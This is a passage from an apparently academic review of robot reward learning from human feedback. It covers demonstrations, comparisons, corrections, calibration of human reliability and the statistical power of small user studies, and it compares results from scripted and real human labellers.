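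Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as one of the options in each question, so that the person always has at least one reasonable trajectory to choose. With a poor demonstration, this version learned as much from ten questions as the standard one did from about 20 on Lunar Lander and far more than 25 on Driver. With a good demonstration, the advantage was smaller. Part of the advantage may come from ranking three trajectories, which gives more information than choosing between two. The user study used neither the rankings nor this version.

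### Fifteen people and a physical robot

In the user study, 15 people, six of them with experience in robotics, trained a physical Fetch robot with two systems. One system learned from five demonstrations, and the other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants steered the arm from a keyboard after some practice, and the experimenters balanced the order of the systems. For each learned reward function, the experimenters trained a policy in simulation and ran it three times on the robot, in a different layout from the one used for teaching.

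Participants thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.0201 for both questions). They did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait of about 45 seconds for each comparison, or 11 minutes over the session. One found it hard to tell what they were being asked in the comparisons.

Palan and colleagues had chosen the two budgets so that a simulated user would bring both systems about equally close to the true reward, but the participants clearly preferred one system. The simplest explanation is that, relative to comparisons, demonstrations by people were less useful than demonstrations by the planner. Unlike the planner, people had to control the robot with a keyboard, and several said they had trouble controlling it.

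The robot trained on demonstrations alone also failed in a consistent way. It often did not reach for the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one test layout, the box was closer to the robot than it had been during teaching, so the learned penalty for approaching it outweighed the benefit of reaching the goal. People who steer well clear of the box in every demonstration could cause this error, and more demonstrations would repeat it. The missing denominator could also favour distance from the box, but it would have affected the simulated user as well.

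The tie might also not have carried over because the simulation measured alignment, while the participants judged behaviour. Palan and colleagues list the true weights for the simulated Fetch task as −0.6 for distance to the goal, −0.3 for height and 0.9 for distance to the box. A learner that gets only the goal weight wrong, setting it to −0.1, has an alignment of 0.90, and so does one that gets only the box weight wrong, setting it to 0.35. But the robot with the weak goal weight gains little reward from reaching for the goal, especially if the box is nearby. Two systems can therefore tie on alignment and behave very differently in a new layout.

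The two systems tied in simulation but not with real people, which is good evidence that the simulation did not accurately predict how they would compare in practice. It is weaker evidence about how much of the difference came from poor steering, because the study changed the source of the feedback, the measure and the layout at once.

It also makes the lack of a comparisons-only condition more serious. DemPref's demonstration came from the same people and the same keyboard as the five that worked so badly. It may have helped, made no difference, or pushed the robot slightly in the wrong direction while the 15 comparisons made up for it. The simulated saving of ten comparisons on Fetch does not show which of these happened, because it assumes a demonstration from the planner.

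A useful test would give one group only comparisons, and another group the same amount of time for a demonstration and fewer comparisons. The result would depend partly on how quickly the system selects questions. At 45 seconds each, ten comparisons mean seven and a half minutes of waiting, so even a rough demonstration could be worthwhile if it is quick. In later experiments, Bıyık and colleagues sped up the search by selecting questions from a precomputed set of 500,000, which reduces the time a demonstration can save.

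### The order of feedback and the choice of questions

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether the demonstration should come before the comparisons. They used four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each, and a simulated human who gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparison questions. Alignment was consistently higher when the learner used the demonstration before choosing its questions, as their theorem predicts, but the difference was small. Leaving out the demonstration lowered alignment much more, particularly when the learner had asked only a few questions.

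These conditions favoured demonstrations. The simulated human demonstrated the best trajectory in the precomputed set, and the learner assumed a β of 0.2, ten times the usual value, because no human had steered the arm. Bıyık and colleagues used a single demonstration because with more, both orders reached high alignment and differed little. In the user study, everyone who used DemPref gave the demonstration first, so the study did not test the effect of order.

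The way the robot chooses its questions has better support. The older method, volume removal, looks for pairs where the robot can't predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues replaced it with information gain, which can be written as

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the robot asks a person to compare two identical trajectories. The robot has one bit of uncertainty about the answer, but the person has no basis for choosing, so the information gain is zero. Now suppose that half of the plausible weights strongly favour one trajectory and half the other. The robot is just as uncertain, but the person knows the answer, so the gain is close to one bit. Volume removal gives both pairs the highest possible score.

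In simulation, information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks and fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people about Driver and Tosser (a simulated robot that throws an object into baskets) and 12 people about the physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method produced each one.

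People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart on Driver and Tosser, but not on Fetch. On Driver and Tosser, they watched one movement optimized for each learned reward function, and significantly preferred the movement from the reward function learned through information gain (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues skipped this step on Fetch because the optimization would have taken too long.

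This advantage held with people because near-identical options are hard to judge, a difficulty that simulations capture fairly well with the Boltzmann rule. The participants only answered questions, so the result does not depend on how well people steer. However, DemPref's user study used volume removal, so neither paper tested human demonstrations combined with information-gain questions on people. Bıyık and colleagues mention later research suggesting that such questions, though easy, can make people think the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned.

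*CRED* (2026) provides further evidence that the choice of questions affects how hard they are for people to answer. Participants answered six comparisons per task on a tabletop and a navigation task, with instructions that defined a true reward. They found the questions from the proposed method easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding. The study used only comparisons, so it can't show whether a demonstration would have helped.

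### Better ways to use a demonstration

Two recent papers start from the problem that a poor demonstration can mislead a learner. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, include the comparisons-only condition, but with a scripted oracle in their main experiments. They first learn a reward function from 50 demonstrations, or 100 when the robot works from images. They then keep it fixed and use comparisons to train a second network that adds a correction:

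learned reward = reward from demonstrations + correction from comparisons

Across eight simulated tasks, combining demonstrations with comparisons generally worked much better than comparisons alone. On manipulation tasks that gave the learner exact positions, a simple reward written by hand or by a language model was a slightly better starting point than demonstrations. Cao and colleagues think the demonstrations kept the robot too close to the movements it had seen. When the robot worked from images, demonstrations were the best starting point.

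Their paper also shows that putting demonstrations first can fail. On a button-pressing task, they trained one network on demonstrations and then on comparisons, and success stalled at 20%. With the fixed reward and separate correction, success reached 100%. A Bayesian learner like DemPref keeps the demonstrations as part of its belief after each new answer, but training a neural network on comparisons can overwrite what it learned before.

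Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, object more directly to DemPref's starting belief. They argue that if the demonstrations are poor, the robot wastes its first questions correcting the errors those demonstrations introduced. Their method therefore keeps only part of what the demonstrations suggest. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. The method then keeps the estimated weight for the laptop, discards the one for the person, and sets the weight for an irrelevant apple close to zero. The robot next asks about the distance to the person and tells the user to focus on it.

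In simulation, the corrected starting belief beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated demonstrator ignored some features entirely, and a simulated human who received an explanation considered only the features it named. Real people are unlikely to be so selective, so the user study is important. In that study, the corrected starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective.

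The method identifies neglected features by their high variance in the demonstrations. This works for a person who pays attention to the laptop and forgets everything else. But someone who consistently steers too far around the box would produce little variance, so the method would presumably treat that feature as well taught and keep the error.

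## Corrections, stops and the choice of feedback type, tested on simulated and real people

Corrections and stops let a person respond while the robot is still moving. A robot that understands several feedback types could also choose which one to request. Most tests of these ideas have used simulated humans. The two main user studies are small, and neither reports a statistical test of whether the extra feedback types helped.

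### A learner for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Mehta and Losey, in a 2022 preprint that later appeared in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, assume that whatever a person does is better than slightly different versions of it. Their program takes a demonstrated path, bends it smoothly at random, and trains a neural network to give the original a higher total reward R than the bent copy. The training penalty for one such pair is

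−log [ exp R(original) / (exp R(original) + exp R(copy)) ]

This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1. The penalty is 0.31 if the network scores the original one unit above the copy, and 1.31 if it scores the original one unit below.

A correction produces two kinds of pairs. The corrected stretch of movement should score higher than the stretch the robot had planned, and higher than bent copies of itself. For comparisons, the pairs come directly from the person's ranking. The learner adds up the penalties and trains three networks, whose average is the learned reward. When the robot chooses a comparison, it looks for two paths that the three networks rank differently. An optimizer then calculates the arm's best path under the learned reward, which avoids the long trial and error of reinforcement learning.

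The assumption that a corrected path is better than bent copies of it is strong. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop shows that the planned path was too close, but may not push it to exactly the right distance. If people tend to stop pushing as soon as the path looks acceptable, the arm will usually end up a little too close.

Mehta and Losey acknowledge this kind of problem, giving the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration ends short of the goal. They suggest that a future learner might work out which feedback types are biased, but their published learner weights all types equally.

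In the main simulation, 15 simulated humans taught a Franka arm to carry a cup of coffee, either close to the table or around a laptop. Mehta and Losey tested all seven combinations of demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, with six interactions each. The version with two of each type had significantly lower regret than every version with only one or two types (p < 0.05). It did about as well as a Bayesian learner that knew the relevant features in advance (p = 0.548).

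The number of interactions was equal, but the simulated human gave all the demonstrations before any training, while each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt. Mehta and Losey think this is why corrections, alone or with demonstrations, did better than the other versions with one or two feedback types. Some of the advantage of corrections may therefore come from seeing the robot's mistakes first. A person could get the same advantage with demonstrations by watching the result of each one before giving the next.

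In their other simulations, performance depended heavily on which features the learner could represent. DemPref, which uses a list of features, learned better than the neural network when the list included all the relevant ones. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse with each additional comparison because it fitted every answer using only the two features it had. The 500 simulated humans in this test made only random errors, so the directional error came entirely from the learner.

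### Fifteen people teach a real arm

For the user study, Mehta and Losey recruited 15 people on campus to teach a physical Franka arm. Five people taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep its distance from the user, and five to scoop with a cup and pour. Each person taught one task to four different learners, in a balanced order, with six interactions per learner:

| Learner | How it works | Feedback from each person |
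|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's | learns a reward function as described above | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 comparisons |
| Ibarz and colleagues' Atari learner, adapted | imitates first, then learns a reward function from comparisons | 2 demonstrations, 4 comparisons |
| Behaviour cloning | copies the demonstrated actions, without a reward function | 6 demonstrations |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | learns a reward function that separates the person's movements from the robot's | 6 demonstrations |

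The experimenters assigned the tasks, so they could compute regret. Mehta and Losey's learner had the lowest average regret on all three tasks. Its advantage over the Atari and adversarial learners was significant on every task, but its advantage over behaviour cloning was significant only on the task of keeping away from the user.

The survey results were similar. Participants thought Mehta and Losey's robot had learned the task better than the other three. They would rather use it again than the Atari or adversarial learner, but showed no significant preference for it over behaviour cloning (p = 0.353). Mehta and Losey point out that speed may have influenced these answers, since a session took about 10 minutes with their learner or behaviour cloning and more than 15 with the other two.

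Participants did not find any learner significantly easier to give feedback to than the others. Their answers about whether they liked giving several types of feedback also did not differ significantly between learners. This provides little support for the idea that people want to give more than one type.

Mehta and Losey tested only the three-type version of their learner with people, because it had done best in simulation. They did not test the versions that use one or two feedback types, so the learners compared in the user study differ in algorithm as well as in feedback. The results show that the complete system works with real pushes on a real arm and needs less data than two learners designed for long training. They don't show whether the corrections or the comparisons contributed anything.

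With behaviour cloning and the adversarial learner, participants could correct part of a movement instead of demonstrating it all again. They kept demonstrating, because after two demonstrations the robot was still far from doing what they wanted. Real people may only bother with corrections once the robot is nearly right, which the simulation left out because its simulated human gives corrections on a schedule.

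### Estimating how reliable a person is

Ghosal and colleagues tried to improve fusion in a different way, by measuring β separately for each feedback type. In a calibration phase, the person gives feedback for reward functions that the experimenter already knows. The program then finds the β that makes this feedback most probable.

Suppose someone answers 20 comparisons in which one option is always better by one unit, and gets 15 right. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is ln(15/5), or about 1.1, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.1. If all 20 answers are right, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so there is no finite estimate unless the program sets an upper limit or uses a prior. Larger differences between the options make the estimate more precise.

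The simulations used a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours, each with its own reward. The simulated human gave five pieces of feedback for each of four calibration rewards, then five more for the reward the learner had to infer. When the simulated human followed the Boltzmann rule, learning with a fitted β worked almost as well as knowing the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, using the fitted β worked much better than assuming β = 1.

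Biased simulated humans were a harder test, because no value of β describes them exactly. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrators who were myopic or had the extremal bias, which makes people focus on the best moment, but it didn't help with optimistic ones. Ghosal and colleagues also combined myopia with extremal bias, and rescaled regret so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random behaviour. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two results are hard to tell apart.

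The biases differ partly in whether the same β suits a person under different rewards. If it doesn't, calibrating on one reward helps little with the next. The same β roughly suited myopic demonstrators across rewards but not optimistic ones, plausibly because how much harm optimism does depends on where the good and bad tiles are.

The behaviour also has to fit the true reward better than it fits other rewards. With very strong myopia, the Boltzmann model fitted the demonstrations well, but about equally well under every reward, so the learner couldn't identify the true one. A good fit during calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will be accurate.

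The benefit also varied by feedback type. A fitted β substantially improved learning from myopic comparisons over a limited range of the bias, but the improvement for myopic stops was slight and not significant.

### When a comparison reveals more than a demonstration

Grid simulations by Ghosal and colleagues confirmed the result of their small example with extreme and mild options. When every feedback type had the same β, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration at low β and less informative at high β.

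In a calculation for the robot arm, the robot doesn't know whether a person wants the arm high or low, fast or slow, and near the box or far from it, which makes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits of uncertainty. On each question, a movement can be clearly right (worth 2), clearly wrong (−2), slightly right in ten ways (0.2 each) or slightly wrong in ten ways (−0.2 each). In a demonstration, the person makes a choice on all three questions at once. In a comparison, the person chooses between a clearly high path and a clearly low path that are otherwise identical.

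| β | Information from the comparison | Information from the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 1 | 0.87 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 2.23 bits |
| 5 | 1.00 bits | 3.00 bits |

At β = 1, the demonstrator chooses a slightly right or slightly wrong option 73% of the time on each question, and the comparison omits those options. At β = 5, the demonstrator nearly always picks the clearly right option on all three questions, but the comparison covers only one question.

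This seems to conflict with the usual advice to begin with demonstrations, which Mehta and Losey follow by default, citing the theorem of Bıyık and colleagues. But that theorem assumes the robot will collect demonstrations. If people steer badly, it may be best to ask for comparisons from the start.

A learner that picks the feedback type uses β twice, to choose the request and to interpret the response. Ghosal and colleagues tested these uses separately in simulation. In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Correcting β for the choice of request mattered most, because it led the learner to request comparisons more often. In another test, the default of 10 was too high for every type and demonstrations were the most reliable. The learner was already requesting mostly demonstrations, so it gained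 more from interpreting them less confidently.

### Seven people and a slippery grid

In the user study, seven people gave demonstrations and comparisons for five assigned reward functions in the same kind of grid. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating difficult. The marker moved six steps per second, so a 25-step demonstration lasted about four seconds, and if the person didn't press a key in time, the marker kept moving in its last direction. People had unlimited time for comparisons. The screen showed the reward for each colour and how many steps each path spent on it, so they could work out the answer with simple arithmetic.

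For each reward function, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four. They then compared learning with this fitted β to learning with β = 1:

| Feedback used | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | much better | 0.0001 |

Fitting β helped most when the learner chose the feedback type. With β = 1 for both types, the learner could not account for the demonstrations being far less reliable. Fitting made little difference for comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly, and underestimating a reliable person's β does little harm when there is only one feedback type.

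The study supports calibration when one feedback type is much harder to give than another. It doesn't show that people are generally worse at demonstrating, because the interface created the difference. The p-values compare two values of β on the same kind of feedback, so they don't test fusion. None of them tests choosing between two feedback types against using comparisons alone. Since people's comparisons were nearly perfect, a robot that requested only comparisons might have done just as well.

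Everyone gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, and the learner made its choices later, during the analysis, rather than questioning people live. The participants had therefore practised with all five reward functions before their first scored comparison. In a real session, people would also have to switch between feedback types whenever the robot asked.

Stops appeared only in the simulations. The study also did not test whether a β measured on assigned goals still applies when people pursue their own goals.

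### Learners that choose among more feedback types

Other learners choose from more types of feedback, but the evidence for them comes mainly from simulated humans. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot that chooses among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no ratings. Before each request, the robot calculates how much information the best query of each type should provide. Averaged over all tasks, it learned better than both DemPref and robots limited to one feedback type.

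In every task that allowed demonstrations, the robot requested one first and then comparisons, though in Lunar Lander it also requested a few more demonstrations. This matches the traditional order, but it also follows from the settings. Fitzgerald and colleagues set β to 20 for all four feedback types and used a nearly perfect program to give the answers. The results of Ghosal and colleagues imply that demonstrations should be most informative under these conditions. With unreliable people and a realistic β, the same method might begin with comparisons.

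When the robot had to make every request from the same starting position, a second demonstration added little because it would be almost identical to the first. Choosing the feedback type for each request had a clear advantage in this case. That advantage doesn't depend on human error, so it is more likely to carry over to real people.

The robot can also take the person's effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned an effort value of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no rating, and the robot then asked for more ratings. They chose these numbers as an example, without measuring anyone's effort. The formula divides information by the logarithm of the effort value, so a demonstration with four times the effort value of a rating has to be only 1.9 times as informative to be worth requesting.

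Callaghan (2023) continued this work in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, using three ways of representing the reward. In sessions with a simulated teacher, the representation affected how often the robot requested each feedback type, and the robot generally learned best when its representation matched the teacher's. A preference for one feedback type may therefore partly reflect how the engineer wrote the reward function.

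Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, studied robots that should avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Among single feedback types, corrections needed the least feedback. Combining types was generally useful, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them when the robot had to avoid vases. This is further evidence against a fixed order, at least with simulated feedback.

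Anand and Saisubramanian also found that their method performed as well as or better than Ghosal and colleagues' method. However, they assumed that human feedback is accurate whenever it arrives, and their simulated human chose only among safe actions. These assumptions remove the main reason to estimate β, so the test doesn't show which method works better with unreliable people. In one of the four tasks, an Atari game, they used recorded demonstrations and eye movements from human players, but those players weren't responding to the learner's requests. Anand and Saisubramanian leave user studies to future work.

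*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a more recent user study, combined two types of real feedback from different people. Twelve participants watched a robot's path next to the correct one and described in words what should change. The researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations to train a physical Franka arm offline. By the end of the sequence, the robot had learned the intended reward. This suggests that a learner can use imprecise verbal corrections. But because the participants did not provide the demonstrations, the study could not detect errors that one person makes in both types of feedback, such as misjudging the height of the gripper.

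Other user studies from 2026 tested better ways to request a single feedback type. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave only demonstrations, without guidance, after watching what the robot had learned, or with an explanation of what it needed. Merker and colleagues collected only comparisons, as did *CRED*. All three studies assigned participants their goals.

### How large an effect these studies could detect

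Small studies can miss useful improvements. In the user studies of Mehta and Losey and of Ghosal and colleagues, each person tried several learners or supplied feedback for several analyses, so the natural test looks at the difference between two conditions within each person. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. These are the results for a standard two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level:

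| Participants | Smallest effect detected with 80% power | Share of people who would do better with the better method | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 95% | 14% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 90% | 20% |
| 12 | 0.9 | 81% | 35% |
| 15 | 0.8 | 78% | 44% |

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference if the effect is real. A study with seven people will usually detect an effect only if it is large enough to help about nine people in ten. An effect of 0.5 would help about 69% of people and could well be worth having, but a study with 15 participants would miss it more than half the time.

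A null result from such a study means a very large effect is unlikely. If the average difference among 15 people is exactly zero, the 95% interval still runs from −0.55 to 0.55 standard deviations. With seven people, it runs from −0.92 to 0.92. Mehta and Losey detected no significant difference in how easy their participants found the four learners, but there could still be a moderate difference in either direction.

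The row for five participants matters because only five people taught each of Mehta and Losey's tasks. The degrees of freedom in their overall test of regret (3 and 12) also match a test on five people, while those in the survey tests (3 and 42) match a test on all 15. With so few people, behaviour cloning could have been considerably worse than their learner on two of the tasks without the difference reaching significance.

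Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect. With seven people, the observed difference must be at least 0.92 standard deviations to count as significant. If the real difference is 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it by more than 80%.

Ghosal and colleagues had more data than the row for seven participants suggests, because each person contributed five trials, for a total of 35. But one person's trials are probably similar, and each estimate of β reuses feedback from that person's other trials. If the differences within a person had a correlation of 0.5, the 35 trials would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. If the published p-values treat all 35 as independent, correcting for that correlation would make the result for demonstrations no longer significant and leave the result for choosing between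 feedback types only just significant.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, a study needs 34 participants, more than twice as many as Mehta and Losey recruited.

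## The same learner trained on scripted and on human labels

In the user studies of fusion, researchers usually changed the feedback and the learner at the same time. Studies of a single feedback type can keep the learner the same. Researchers train it once on labels from a program that knows the true reward and once on labels from people, then score both agents with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues did this when they replaced their oracle with contractors, although their agents also learned from demonstrations. These studies can't show whether fusion works, because errors that a person repeats across several feedback types can't be observed with only one. But they measure most directly how far results with simulated humans carry over to real people.

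### How much a human label is worth

Christiano and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in 2017. For eight simulated robot tasks, they trained agents on 700 comparisons from people, and on 350, 700 or 1,400 from their scripted oracle. Depending on the task, 700 human labels produced about as good an agent as 350 to 700 oracle labels. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels were often about as useful as 3,300 from the oracle.

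Random slips alone could explain these figures. If a person follows the Boltzmann rule but reverses a fraction ε of their answers at random, each answer keeps at most (1 − 2ε)² of its information about the reward, or 64% with 10% reversals and 49% with 15%. More labels would make up for random slips but not for systematic departures from the rule, so an efficiency measured with 700 labels may not hold with 7,000.

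On some tasks, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the oracle's. The clearest case was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels apparently worked better because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the agent less. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score. But in Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

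The Ant result means that these studies partly test the instructions. If one sentence in them had been different, the same contractors might have done no better than the oracle. The individual results are also uncertain, because each human curve comes from a single training run, while the oracle curves average three or five. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also tested which parts of their algorithm mattered, for example by choosing questions at random or training only one reward model. They used only oracle labels for these tests, so the results don't show which version works best with people.

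### Ten labels from a program or from people

A more recent comparison uses far fewer labels. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start with ten labelled pairs of clips. Their method, VOTP, uses a model pretrained on videos of everyday human activities to measure how similar the clips are. It matches unlabelled clips to similar labelled ones and uses the matches to label thousands more pairs. The agent learns entirely from recorded behaviour.

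Luu and colleagues ran VOTP with scripted and human labels on seven datasets. For the walking and hopping robots, they used human labels from an earlier project. For the four robot-arm tasks, they recruited four people with no robotics background. The last column below comes from a separate check in which they set every reward to zero, so the agent could only imitate the recordings.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | All rewards zero |
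|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

Scores were only about three points lower on average with human labels, and Walker2d medium-expert accounts for 17.3 of the 22.3 points lost in total. On the five datasets that don't involve Walker2d, human labels did slightly better on average. The drop on Walker2d medium-expert is much larger than variation between training runs would explain.

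On that dataset, the agent trained on human labels scored lower than one trained with no reward. Half of the recordings come from an expert, so imitation alone gives a good score and a misleading reward can only do harm. The runs overlap, so the agent may not be worse than one without a reward, but the human labels didn't help it. On average, scripted labels added 24.4 points to the score of the agent trained without a reward, and human labels added 21.3, or 87% as much.

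VOTP may be unusually sensitive to a change of labeller. It uses only ten human labels, so one odd answer is a tenth of the human feedback, and the method can copy that answer to many other pairs. A learner with 500 human labels would depend much less on any one of them.

These results don't show whether VOTP would still beat its competitors with human labels. With scripted labels, it came second of nine methods on Walker2d medium-expert. Its score with human labels would put it fifth if the other eight methods kept their scores, but Luu and colleagues didn't run those methods with human labels on this dataset. They compared the methods with human labels only on Hopper medium-replay, where VOTP came first, narrowly ahead of a much slower method. That ranking can't be usefully compared with one from scripted labels, which were ineffective on Hopper medium-replay even in large numbers.

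Another test used a physical robot arm and five or ten human labels per task. VOTP succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, and the same learner without the extra machine-made labels succeeded in 10. This agrees with the simulations, but a difference of five successes could easily be due to chance.

### Does the better method stay better?

For someone choosing a learner, the order of the methods matters more than their exact scores. If every method loses ten points with real people, the simulation still picks the right one. Two recent studies compared a pair of methods with both simulated and real people:

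| Task and method | Simulated humans | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, R4 | −19.9 | −27.7 |
| Reacher, RbRL | −39.1 | −44.6 |
| Hopper, comparing groups of clips | 2,053 | 1,043 |
| Hopper, comparing pairs of clips | 1,221 | 648 |

Higher scores are better in both tasks. The first two rows come from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). The paper's learner, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalizes the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. The older method, RbRL, needs fixed boundaries between the classes and pulls all clips with the same rating towards the same return.

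Eight people took part. Seven rated clips of Reacher, in which a robot arm must touch a target, and six rated clips of Hopper. On Reacher, R4 beat RbRL by 19.2 points with simulated ratings and by 17.0 with human ratings. R4 also did significantly better than RbRL with human ratings on Hopper, but there is no matching result with simulated ratings. The published statistics for Reacher match a test with five observations per method, not seven, but the gap between the methods is large.

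The simulated and human ratings also differed in class balance. The simulated ratings had equal numbers of clips in each class, while people used the classes very unevenly, leaving some with a single clip. R4 draws one clip from every class at each training step, so it would reuse that single clip at every step. Part of its loss with human ratings may come from this imbalance, which a simulation could easily include.

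Kharyal and colleagues also simulated noise by moving some ratings up or down one class. On a different task, R4 with 80% of its ratings moved did about as well as RbRL with 10% moved. This suggests that human ratings should hurt RbRL far more than R4. But with human ratings on Reacher, RbRL lost 5.5 points and R4 lost 7.7. RbRL was already doing badly there and had fewer points to lose, so this result doesn't refute the noise test, but it doesn't support such a large difference in robustness either.

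The absolute results were modest too. The Reacher clips that people rated had an average return of −13.3, so even the agents trained with R4 did worse than the average clip in their training data. Even when a simulation ranks two methods correctly, that doesn't establish that either is good enough to use.

The Hopper rows come from *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025). Their interface arranges clips in clusters and lets the user choose two groups to compare. Comparing a group of five clips with a group of three produces five labelled pairs from a single answer. They compared this interface with the usual one, which shows two clips at a time.

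Across six simulated tasks, the group interface raised normalized returns by 69% (p = 0.009). Ten people with reinforcement learning experience then used both interfaces on Hopper, for 21 minutes each. The group interface gave a 61% higher return, close to the 68% in simulation for the same task, although scores were only about half as high as the simulated ones. It did better in seven of the ten sessions, which would happen by chance about one time in six if the interfaces were equally good. Kompatscher and colleagues therefore don't claim statistical significance.

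The close match between 61% and 68% may be partly luck. The simulated user knew the true average return of every group and used it to pick an even spread of comparisons. Real users had to judge the returns from the videos, and the instructions asked them to follow the program's suggestions two-thirds of the time. Real users also had a time limit, while the simulation was limited by the number of comparisons.

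The reason for the advantage is unclear as well. People produced 87% more labelled pairs with the group interface, so it may have worked better because it supplied more data. When the simulation gave both interfaces the same number of pairs, the advantage was no longer significant (p = 0.08). A version in which the program chose all the groups had a higher average return than the ordinary interface when pairs were unlimited, but a significantly lower one when the numbers were equal. The user study did not test that version, but how much feedback people can give in a fixed time may affect how methods rank as much as the errors people make.

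Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a different kind of improvement with simulated teachers and 16 people. Before asking for any feedback, their method labels recordings of poor behaviour with the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on them. Learners trained this way did at least as well as existing ones, and often better. These labels are the same whoever gives the later feedback, so the method's advantage may depend less on the labeller.

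Such tests should be more common. According to a review that Kharyal and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the algorithms for learning from comparisons proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

### When scripted labels are worse

People's labels don't always reduce an algorithm's performance. An, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed DPPO in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. It trains an agent to act more like the clips people preferred, without using a reward function. They compared it with two versions of Preference Transformer, a reward model from Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) that can take earlier parts of a clip into account. One version used an algorithm called IQL to train an agent from recordings, and the other used one called CQL.

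With human labels, the average scores on six locomotion datasets were 78.8 for DPPO, 67.8 for Preference Transformer with IQL, and 62.2 for Preference Transformer with CQL. When An and colleagues switched to scripted labels, the first two averages changed little, but the CQL average dropped sharply. The ranking stayed the same because the CQL version was already last.

The wider gap with scripted labels could still have misled someone into thinking IQL was the obvious choice. With human labels, the two versions of Preference Transformer were only 5.6 points apart, and the CQL version was ahead on two of the six datasets, so there is only a weak reason to prefer IQL. The two versions use the same kind of reward model, so the effect of changing the labeller evidently depends on how the agent is trained afterwards. Subtracting a typical loss from other studies, such as three points, would therefore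 not correct every simulated score.

An and colleagues conclude, as Kim and colleagues had before them, that researchers shouldn't treat human and scripted labels as interchangeable. But the papers aren't fully independent evidence. An and colleagues used the human labels that Kim and colleagues had published for Hopper and Walker2d, and so did Luu and colleagues. If those labellers had unusual habits, they could affect both sets of results.

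Larger collections of labels help with this problem. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides crowdsourced labels for more than 30 tasks, and agents trained on them were competitive with agents trained on hand-written rewards. When agents learn from recorded data, though, such a result is convincing only if the reward affects how well they perform. On Walker2d medium-expert, an agent trained with no reward also came within ten points of one trained on the true reward.

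### Testing a simulator by its rankings

A simulated human doesn't have to reproduce every human answer to be useful for choosing a learner. It has to put the learners in the right order. To test this, researchers train several methods on simulated feedback and again on human feedback, rank them in each case, and compare the two rankings. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

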